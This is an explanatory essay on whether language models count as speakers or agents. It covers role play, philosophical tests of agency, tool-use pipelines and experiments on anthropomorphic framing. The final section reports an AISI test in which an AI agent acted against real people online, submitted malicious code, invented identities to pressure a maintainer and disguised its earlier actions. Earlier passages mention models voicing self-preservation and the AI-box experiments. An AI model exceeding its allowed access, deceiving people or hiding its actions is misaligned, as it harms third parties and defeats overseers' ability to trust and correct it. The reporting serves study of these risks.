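If a plumber says "I'll come on Friday", the customer learns what the plumber intends as well as when to be at home. People treat speech as evidence of the speaker's beliefs and aims because beliefs and aims normally produce speech. When a language model outputs the same sentence, it is much less clear whose beliefs and aims it reveals, if anyone's.

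### Inferring an author

The output may reflect an author whom the model has inferred. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained only to predict text learns to infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote the text so far. These inferences shape what it outputs next.

Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. After Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, a simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

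Suppose that each token is one statement and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything draws from the first set half the time. If the first k statements all come from that set, then

P(author believes only the first set) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)ᵏ)

Accuracy is 0.67 after one statement and 0.97 after five. Even a perfect guesser would reach only about 0.98 after five, because it would go wrong only when an author who believes everything happened to draw all five statements from one set, which occurs in one article in 48. On these assumptions, the network had picked up nearly all the available information.

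Andreas then set the network's internal state to its average for authors who believed only the first set, and 89 per cent of the output fitted such an author. Without this intervention, the network generated articles of all three types in roughly equal numbers, so there is no good answer to what the network itself believed about the toy world.

Similar effects occur with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network produce praise or complaints. Stephanie Lin and colleagues gave models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers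 to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Only the prompt changed, so a wrong answer can reflect the author the network is imitating more than the information the network contains.

These models are old, and Andreas says the experiments reveal only narrow slices of belief or desire. The experiments still show how a text can seem to have a definite author when the network that produced it has no settled opinions.

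### Role play and twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as continuing a script. The system prompt introduces a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model writes what that character would plausibly say. The paper compares this to improvised theatre because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the conversation at first, and each new sentence rules some out.

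They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. Suppose the answers establish that the object is an animal, larger than a person and native to Africa. The user gives up, and the chatbot names an elephant. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a giraffe, which also fits the earlier answers. A person who had picked an elephant at the start would have to say "elephant" both times.

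Getting different animals shows that nothing had fixed the choice. Getting an elephant every time would be weaker evidence that a choice had been made, because "elephant" may just be by far the most probable answer. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden passage before the game starts. Many current models write hidden passages. If the note stays in the context, it fixes the choice much as writing the object on a slip of paper does for a player.

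Resampling can also help explain why a chatbot said something false. A chatbot that is making something up should give many different answers to the same question, while one with outdated information should repeat the same wrong answer. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might name France, the previous winner, every time. Testing for deception requires varying what the listener appears to know. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone could expose the lies by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

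Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no true voice behind its characters. A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has shown that the training text included threatening characters, but hasn't uncovered a hidden self with its own plans. Their argument is convincing for base models, which they set out to describe. They say it is "unclear" how fine-tuning affects their account.

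### A stable character

Fine-tuning favours some characters over others. If developers reward honest answers across a huge number of conversations, they repeatedly push the network in the same direction, and a dishonest character becomes harder to bring out. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Ethan Perez and others in which some training on human ratings made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

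In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of several open models that tracks how strongly a model is behaving as its trained assistant character. When they pushed the activity away from the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as someone else. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved the activity the same way, so an ordinary conversation can weaken the assistant character.

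A speaker needs more than a stable character. Sherlock Holmes has one, but Arthur Conan Doyle chose Holmes's words. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a proposal by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that something has no mental states of its own if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This condition excludes Holmes and a marionette, but not a chatbot, because no developer had any view about the particular reply it gave.

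However, a program that assembled stories by rolling dice would also meet this condition. The condition excludes puppets, but meeting it does not show that a system has beliefs. A trained assistant is at least consistent enough that its behaviour in one conversation is evidence of how it will behave in the next. Whether it also has aims depends on what counts as having them, and philosophers have proposed very different tests.

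### Three tests of agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) bases agency on how a system learned. The paper contrasts AlexNet, which labels pictures, with DQN, which plays Atari video games. In training, AlexNet received the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN's only feedback was the game's score, and its moves changed what appeared on the screen. To do well, it had to learn that a move that earns nothing now can lead to points later.

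DQN does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move earns no points, its current estimate is 2, and it leads to a position with an estimate of 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for the move goes up even though the move earned nothing.

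For Butlin, an agent is a system whose outputs result from learning, through the effects of its earlier outputs, what leads to good results over several steps. It remains an agent after training stops. A base model doesn't qualify because it learned from a fixed body of text that its predictions couldn't change. An assistant is different if its training rewards whole replies, because an early word can then be useful by making a good ending possible.

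In a later paper that the lecture slides describe, Butlin accepts such assistants as agents, with the reservation that their training scores single replies rather than whole conversations. That reservation doesn't apply to models that developers now also train on long tasks, where each command affects what the model receives next. The paper treats base models as borderline cases because they can also learn from examples within a prompt.

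Butlin holds that a system trained only to copy an agent isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning and then trained smaller models to reproduce about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning, as Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe in *Transforming Agency*. By Butlin's test, R1 is an agent and the smaller models aren't, although they work through problems in much the same way. The distinction may help explain where a system's aims came from, but it is little help in predicting what the system will do.

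In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that the models have the first, so the open question is whether the models also act in ways that show beliefs and desires. On interpretationism, the view that Lederman and Mahowald relied on, only the behaviour matters. On representationalism, the internal states must guide behaviour in the right way, which researchers can investigate by looking inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who did everything by text could obviously have beliefs and desires, in reply to critics who might object that a chatbot has too little behaviour to explain because it only produces text. As evidence of planning, they cite experiments with bargaining games. In one game, a player proposes how to split some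 money, and the other player can accept the split or leave both with nothing. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious objection to treating a chatbot as an agent, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent, so one may want to win at chess while another has no interest in it. Another is that the chatbot has a single hidden goal in all its conversations, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent answers are lies. Some hidden goal will fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so this reply needs to yield predictions, for example that a chatbot will drop a correct answer when the user sounds annoyed. Goldstein and Levinstein do not settle the question and call for more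 tests of stability.

The case looks stronger for "language agents" (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*), which call a model repeatedly to pursue goals stored as readable text. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a wide range of theories imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. Butlin objects that storing a goal isn't the same as wanting something. The slides illustrate this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so. People's desires adjust to one another over time, while the goals of many language agents stay exactly as a designer typed them. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object on more practical grounds that these systems are as unpredictable as the models inside them, so users shouldn't count on them to keep coherent goals.

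Barandiaran and Almendros require far more. Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The bacterium produces and maintains itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- *Normativity.* Some things are good or bad for it because of what it needs to survive.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* It is the source of its own behaviour. A hospital patient whom a nurse washes and feeds benefits from the interaction but isn't the one acting.

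They argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions because people build and maintain it, developers set its goals, and nothing is at stake for it. Memory and tools partly help with the third, since a system that keeps acting on its own output depends less on each new prompt. But they think ChatGPT still performs operations rather than actions, because what it does has a purpose only from the outside. They call it a "library-that-talks".

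| Test | Base model | Assistant | Tool-using agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from consequences (Butlin) | Fails, or borderline | Passes, with reservations | Passes if it learned from the results of its actions |
| Explanation by beliefs and desires (Goldstein and Levinstein) | At most for the character in a given text | Undecided, because of instability | Better case, if its goals stay stable |
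| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Fails | Fails | Fails, but partly meets one condition |

Goldstein and Levinstein wrote about chatbots, so the other two entries in their row extend their reasoning. The self-maintenance test counts a bacterium as an agent but excludes a system that can plan a journey and buy the tickets. The test is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do, though it may be a good guide to whether anything matters to the system. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) define agency more loosely, as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A tool-using system easily meets this definition.

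Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on where one draws its boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from the same earlier definition as Barandiaran and Almendros, but argues that one must choose a frame of reference before judging whether a system is an agent. In a clinic's booking system, for example, the network alone only responds to text. If one also counts the timer, memory and diary as part of the system, it can send reminders nobody asked for and fill cancelled appointments.

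### Copies and notes

Even a system that passed every test would differ from a human speaker in basic ways. The same network can serve thousands of people at once, and nothing from one conversation reaches another unless software stores it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Stored notes give the model some continuity, but anyone who can edit them can change what it does next.

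It is also unclear what "I" refers to in a chatbot's output. Shanahan and colleagues consider what a chatbot playing a character afraid of being shut down might try to save: the computers, all the copies now running, one conversation, or a saved record someone could use to restart that conversation. A person seldom has to choose, because they have one body and one life. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) says that present systems have no self worth preserving, but that longer lifetimes and lasting memory could make talk of selfhood more reasonable.

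Separate copies cause practical problems too. A receptionist who has just offered someone Tuesday at ten will remember this when the next caller asks. Two copies of a chatbot could offer the same slot to two patients at the same time. The clinic can prevent a double booking if its diary software allows only one booking per slot, so a shared record partly replaces the receptionist's memory.

### From sentence to command

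Suppose the clinic's chatbot outputs "Book Lena Ortiz on Tuesday at 10:00." At first, the clinic's software only displays this to the receptionist as a suggestion. She remembers that Ortiz asked for Wednesday and ignores it, so nothing happens to the diary. Later, the clinic connects the chatbot to the diary, and the same sentence goes through these steps:

1. The network produces the sentence one token at a time, as before. Its context now includes an instruction that a line in this form makes a booking.
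2. A parser, a program that splits text into labelled parts, recognises the form and extracts the name, day and time.
3. The clinic's software checks that the slot is free and that the chatbot has permission to book it, then enters the appointment.
4. The software turns the result into text, such as "Confirmed" or "Slot taken", and adds it to the context.
5. The network continues from the longer text, perhaps with a message to Ortiz or another command.

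Most systems use a stricter format than an English sentence, with the name of a tool followed by labelled values, but the sequence is the same. Barandiaran and Almendros mention the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in 2024 as a standard way of connecting models to tools. The network never accesses the diary directly, so developers can require a person's approval before the booking goes through, and they can remove that requirement without changing the network.

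The comparison with speech breaks down when a model's booking request goes to a parser instead of a receptionist. A spoken request works only if the listener understands it and agrees to act, and even a wedding vow changes something only because other people recognise it. With a parser, no understanding or trust is needed, so the closest human counterpart to the output is pressing a button or submitting a form. The output can make the booking whether or not it meets the conditions for assertion.

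Mistakes in statements and actions are also found differently. If the chatbot outputs "Your appointment is on Tuesday" but the diary lists Ortiz for Wednesday, the sentence is false, and anyone can find the error by checking the diary. If the chatbot books Tuesday when Ortiz asked for Wednesday, the diary matches the chatbot's output, so somebody has to check what Ortiz wanted to find the error.

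Role play is less reassuring when a model's text leads to action. Shanahan writes of an assistant that carries out plans for a user: "Real emails are sent, real items are purchased." A model playing a swindler can empty a real bank account. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

An agent repeats these steps many times. The lecture slides describe Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controlled 25 characters. At each time step, the software combined a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories into a prompt for the character's next action. It then carried out that action in the town and stored what the character observed. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and organised the event, although nobody had scripted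 those steps.

Repetition makes small errors more serious. In a chat, the user can ignore a bad answer, but in a loop each result becomes the starting point for the next command. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that is 98 per cent accurate at baking a cake and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98 and the errors are independent, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is

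0.98ⁿ

This is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.36 for fifty. The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. But an agent that receives "Slot taken" can try another time, so a long task may succeed even if individual steps often fail. A wrong booking that returns "Confirmed" is much harder to catch, because nothing in the result indicates that Ortiz wanted another day.

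## How human comparisons affect what people believe about AI systems

A clinic manager deciding whether a chatbot may book appointments without a receptionist's approval will probably chat with it first. If its replies are clear and polite, she may conclude that it can manage the schedule. That would be a reasonable guess about a job applicant, but it has often been wrong about language models. So has the opposite guess, that a program which only predicts words can't manage anything.

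### From fluency to ability

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) explains why fluency is a bad guide to a model's other abilities. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. Choosing "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence. Telling someone where the keys are also takes functional competence, because the speaker has to remember where they are and have some idea of what the other person already knows.

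In people, language and thought depend on different neural mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people with aphasia struggle with grammar but can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what someone else is thinking, so even in humans, poor language doesn't prove poor thinking.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal competence but patchy functional competence, which often required special fine-tuning or help from other software. They suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms for the two, as people have. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises the possibility that developers would have to create this separation with new architectures or training. Models have since improved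 enormously at functional tasks, largely through more fine-tuning and more tools, and no developer has announced such a redesign.

The gap that Mahowald and colleagues described has therefore narrowed, but their warning still holds, because the models that described X-rays nobody had attached did so as fluently as they described real ones.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" encourages the opposite mistake. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, coined it for a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper covers other subjects, such as the environmental impact of large models and the prejudices in their training data. But people often use the phrase to predict that a model can only repeat its training text, as a parrot repeats what it has heard. That prediction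 failed by 2023, when a language model in the FunSearch system helped find a solution to a case of the cap set problem, in mathematics, that was better than any previously known. The phrase also leaves out much of how models work, including internal states that represent a concept in several languages at once. Bender's claim about meaning is separate, and someone can consistently hold that a model means nothing by what it writes, even when it writes a valid proof.

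Both mistakes rely on evidence that weak and strong models have in common. How much a piece of evidence should change one's mind depends on the ratio

P(evidence | able) / P(evidence | unable)

Suppose 90 per cent of people who know tax law could write a fluent page about it, and 10 per cent of people who don't. A fluent page would then turn even odds that its writer knows tax law into odds of 9 to 1. If 99 per cent of chatbots that know tax law write fluently about it, and 98 per cent of those that don't, a fluent page raises even odds only to about 1.01 to 1. Training on next-word prediction is no better as evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the strongest current models had that training, and so did models that can't add two numbers. A clinic manager assessing a booking chatbot would learn more from a hundred test bookings, including some with awkward requests.

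### Why text suggests a mind

Hardly anyone who sees a generated picture of a lonely house concludes that the software is lonely, but people are more likely to think this of a chatbot that writes about loneliness. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They point out that until recently only people could keep up a varied and relevant conversation, so conversation was good evidence of a person. Descartes thought conversation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Pictures and tunes were never treated as such evidence, because cameras and music boxes have long produced them without thinking.

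Reinecke adds in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that infants who can't yet talk already treat communication as a sign of an agent, often a better sign than appearance. The tendency may go back to a time when mistaking wind in the grass for a predator was much less dangerous than the reverse.

People can also attribute agency to things that don't use language. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and all but one of the viewers described the shapes as agents that chased, fought or tried to escape. The shapes moved as if in response to one another, and this apparent responsiveness may be the other part of the explanation, along with language. A finished picture doesn't respond to anyone or call itself "I". According to a review that *The Embodied Hijack* cites, people most reliably attribute beliefs and goals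 to artificial systems that both produce language and respond to what users do.

If this is right, an image generator that revised its picture after each criticism should seem more like a mind than the same pictures hung on a wall. This is still a guess, because the experiments below vary how a system communicates or how people describe it, and none compares a chatbot with a generator of images or music.

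### Changing the description

Freire and colleagues also suspect that grammar affects what people believe about AI systems. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Many critics want journalists to avoid such verbs, and there is some reason to expect wording to matter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, cite experiments in which people who read a description of crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who read a description of it as a "beast".

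*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the critics' assumption on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered again. Of these, 718 read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which the researchers had edited into two versions. One version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

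Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including beliefs about who is to blame for harm, whether people may lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are with an effect than without one, or the reverse. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on one. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on seven and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, but one weak result in 13 could easily be chance.

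The other 97 participants read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared it to nuclear weapons. They became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was. Hou and colleagues compared these participants' answers only with the ones they gave before reading, not with those of a control group. The result on society is more reliable because the question was identical both times, whereas the questions on safety testing differed. Even these articles apparently did not change views on whether AI will replace human workers.

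*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) asked 954 people which of two fictional products they would trust more. In each pair, one description used human-like wording and the other didn't. Participants picked the human-like description 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

People's preference for human-like descriptions depended on the product rather than the kind of wording. In the first round, the researchers used wording about thinking, such as "know" and "decide", only for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and people chose those descriptions 56.5 per cent of the time. In the second round, the researchers described the same products with wording about acting, such as "collect" and "monitor", and people chose those descriptions 55 per cent of the time. They used the wording about thinking for tutoring and shopping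 apps instead, where people chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. Perhaps people like a personal assistant to sound a bit human, however a writer achieves it.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 people into four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were higher after the companion video, averaging 2.76 compared with 2.40 in the other groups. For emotional capacities the averages were 2.15 and 1.62, and for cognitive ones 5.00 and 4.47. The video did not persuade participants that language models can get tired or hungry. The difference remained when the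 researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues changed only the verbs, whereas the companion video changed the message by presenting language models as potential companions with intentions. That is closer to the difference between a virus and a beast. Chen and colleagues also asked about mental capacities immediately afterwards, while Hou and colleagues asked about blame, jobs and testing. A reader can believe that a chatbot thinks and still blame its developer when it gives the wrong opening hours. Some of Chen's participants may also have guessed from the video which answer was expected, which is much harder to do from a few altered verbs.

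Beliefs about models' mental capacities also had little influence on what people did. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies contained a contradiction, such as the claims that people can dive at a sunken city and that the authorities have banned diving there. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but participants gave the same answer as Theta 77 per cent of the time after that video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 76 per cent after no video.

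The machine video had one useful effect. Its viewers went along with self-contradictory replies 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for all participants. Using Theta also seemed to weaken the companion video's influence. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities at an average of 5.8 if they gave their ratings before the task, and 5.4 if they gave them afterwards.

### Changing the system

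Developers can make a system more human-like by giving it a voice or a name, for example. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people ask a simulated language model 20 set questions. Everyone received the same answers, except that the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants also heard the answers in a synthetic voice.

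Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people investment advice from a chatbot that had eight versions. Each version had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code number, and a chatty or mechanical style. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed a Gemini model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people each had 18 exchanges with it. Another 57 people talked to versions that varied in empathy.

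| Change to the system | Effect on perceived human-likeness | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice added (Cohn and colleagues) | About +0.7 on a scale up to 25 | None on overall trustworthiness, but higher ratings of accuracy |
| Human photo, name and style instead of machine-like ones (Reani and colleagues) | +0.57 on a 7-point scale | None detected |
| Maximal instead of minimal warmth (Kadambi and colleagues) | +1.31 on a 7-point scale | +0.60 |
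| Maximal instead of minimal competence (Kadambi and colleagues) | None detected | +2.31 |

The first figure assumes that the analysis was coded in the usual way. The studies also report standardised effects of 0.35 and 0.40 for the next two rows, and 0.72 for competence and trust. Kadambi's figures seem to come from a different formula from Reani's, so it is better to compare the effects in scale points.

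Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, and it was the only change in the table meant to alter the quality of the answers. People who get muddled replies about biology stop trusting the source, whatever its tone. Cohn and Reani kept the substance of the answers constant, so their participants didn't have that reason to trust one version more. It is a little worrying that a voice still made identical answers seem more accurate, but it didn't make people rate errors as less risky or say they would check the answers less often. The word "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier.

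Reani and colleagues conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, but their randomised comparison doesn't establish this. The eight adviser designs together explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human-like the adviser seemed, and they had no detectable direct effect on trust. The rest of the argument depends on correlations between questionnaire answers. People who found the adviser more human-like also trusted it more, but this may be because some people give generous ratings to everything.

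The missing effect on trust doesn't refute the argument either. In the study's data, each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.2 points more trust in the adviser's competence. Even if that link were entirely causal, the most human-like design would raise trust by

0.57 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11 points

on a seven-point scale. With about 157 people per design, the study would usually miss an effect that small.

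A human manner does not always reassure people. Across all participants, those who found the adviser more human-like thought its recommendation slightly riskier, with a correlation of 0.10. The direct link was clearer among those who knew a lot about finance, at 0.16 points of perceived risk for each point of human-likeness.

Kadambi's participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and their age may have affected the results. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared 1,530 American adults from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human-like than the other generations did.

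### Believing in a mind and taking its advice

People often use "anthropomorphism" for two beliefs that have different effects, that a system is intelligent and that it has feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT on both. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for traits such as memory and planning, and 12 for states such as happiness and fear. About 57 per cent thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, though half of all participants rated its consciousness at 6 or less.

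The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT intelligent switched more often, and those who credited it with feelings switched slightly less. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness correlated at −0.10 with switching, and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link.

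The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own. Those who believed ChatGPT was intelligent were more likely to defer to it, even though following the advice left their accuracy essentially unchanged.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they didn't follow it more. The trust ratings alone would have suggested that believing machines are conscious leads people to defer to them. Colombatto and colleagues add that feelings might matter more when the advice is about a relationship than when it is about the population of Colombia. Because they measured beliefs without changing them, they also can't say whether thinking ChatGPT was intelligent caused anyone to follow its advice.

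Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like …" and obtained 11,790 usable answers. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Only 2 per cent chose a friend and 0.5 per cent a thief. Over the period, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those with computers and search engines became less common. By the researchers' measures, human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and warmth by 41 per cent. The metaphors and these measures together predicted about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI.

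The rise in human-likeness scores doesn't necessarily show a growing belief in machine minds. The score comes from a language model that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like whatever the person believes about AI. Over almost the same months, the average rating of ChatGPT's consciousness in Colombatto's surveys fell from 25.6 to 21.5, though the samples differed, which may explain the fall. Still, both trends make sense together if people increasingly gave AI an assistant's work and named it after the job, which wouldn't commit them to any view about whether it has a mind.

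### What a single session cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour and measured beliefs immediately. Their participants had already spent years reading that computers "think" and "learn", so giving half of them one more such article tests only the effect of that article. The effect of all that earlier reading could be much larger, or could have worn off long ago, and the experiments would produce the same results.

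Experiments can also miss small effects that would matter across a large readership. Hou and colleagues had about 360 readers for each style of wording, enough to reliably detect a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take over 6,000 people in each group. Yet if attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would increase the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average from 2.28 to 2.56 per cent. Among 100 million readers, that is about 280,000 more people with an extreme view.

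Short studies also miss people who talk to a chatbot every night. In Colombatto's sample, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious, while frequent users of ordinary chatbots didn't. Using the apps may have changed their views, or people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to install them. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to begin to separate these explanations.

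To test the effect of wording, a news site could randomly assign its regular readers to one style or the other for a year and survey them at intervals. Both groups would still hear colleagues say that ChatGPT "thinks", so even that experiment would probably underestimate the effect.

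## Arguments about danger that rest on the comparison with speech

People draw opposite conclusions about danger from the same comparison, each relying mostly on one premise. Some reason that a machine that only talks can't do much harm, and others that a machine that talks like a person must have a person's drives. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears for institutions that depend on language, while Birhane and McGann, who deny that models use language at all, are dismissive of talk of catastrophe.

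### "It only produces words"

The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. A language model's only output is text.
2. Text has no effect until a person reads it and chooses to act.
3. Therefore a language model can do little harm to people who keep their heads.

This reasoning underlies an old proposal in AI safety to keep a powerful system in a sealed computer and let it communicate only by typing messages to a guard. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing the machine in a text chat. Two people who had been confident they would keep it locked in let it out. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, and two games prove very little. But they show how the conclusion could fail even if the second premise were true, because the guards read the text and chose to do what they were there to prevent.

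The argument depends on the second premise, which requires a model's words to play the same role as a speaker's, in that they affect the world only through a listener. That stops being true once software carries out the output, as with the clinic's bookings.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models, in which AI agents had to solve problems such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer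 to approve the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, but the conditions were too unusual for this figure to be an estimate for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because in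 some runs the agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

All of this happened through text. The attack failed at the point where it needed a human reader's consent, which a defender of the argument could cite and which is a good reason to keep such readers. But the agent had already set up accounts and submitted code without anyone's consent, and AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

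### "It talks as we do, so it has drives like ours"

The alarming counterpart starts from the same likeness:

1. The model talks as people do.
2. People's talk comes from drives such as fear of death and the wish for power.
3. Therefore the model has such drives and may act on them.

Some arguments infer from a model's talk of wants or threats that it has the motives a person would have for saying the same thing. Blake Lemoine came close to this when he asked what LaMDA wants, as does anyone who takes Bing's "I can blackmail you" as a sign of malice. The inference assumes that a model produces these words much as a person does. That assumption fails because evolution gave people their drives, while a model can learn to talk this way from text alone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued along similar lines in 2019 that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with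 the drive to dominate.

Many researchers who worry about AI don't base their arguments on its ability to talk. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. For this argument to hold, the system must pursue goals effectively, but it doesn't have to resemble a person or talk.

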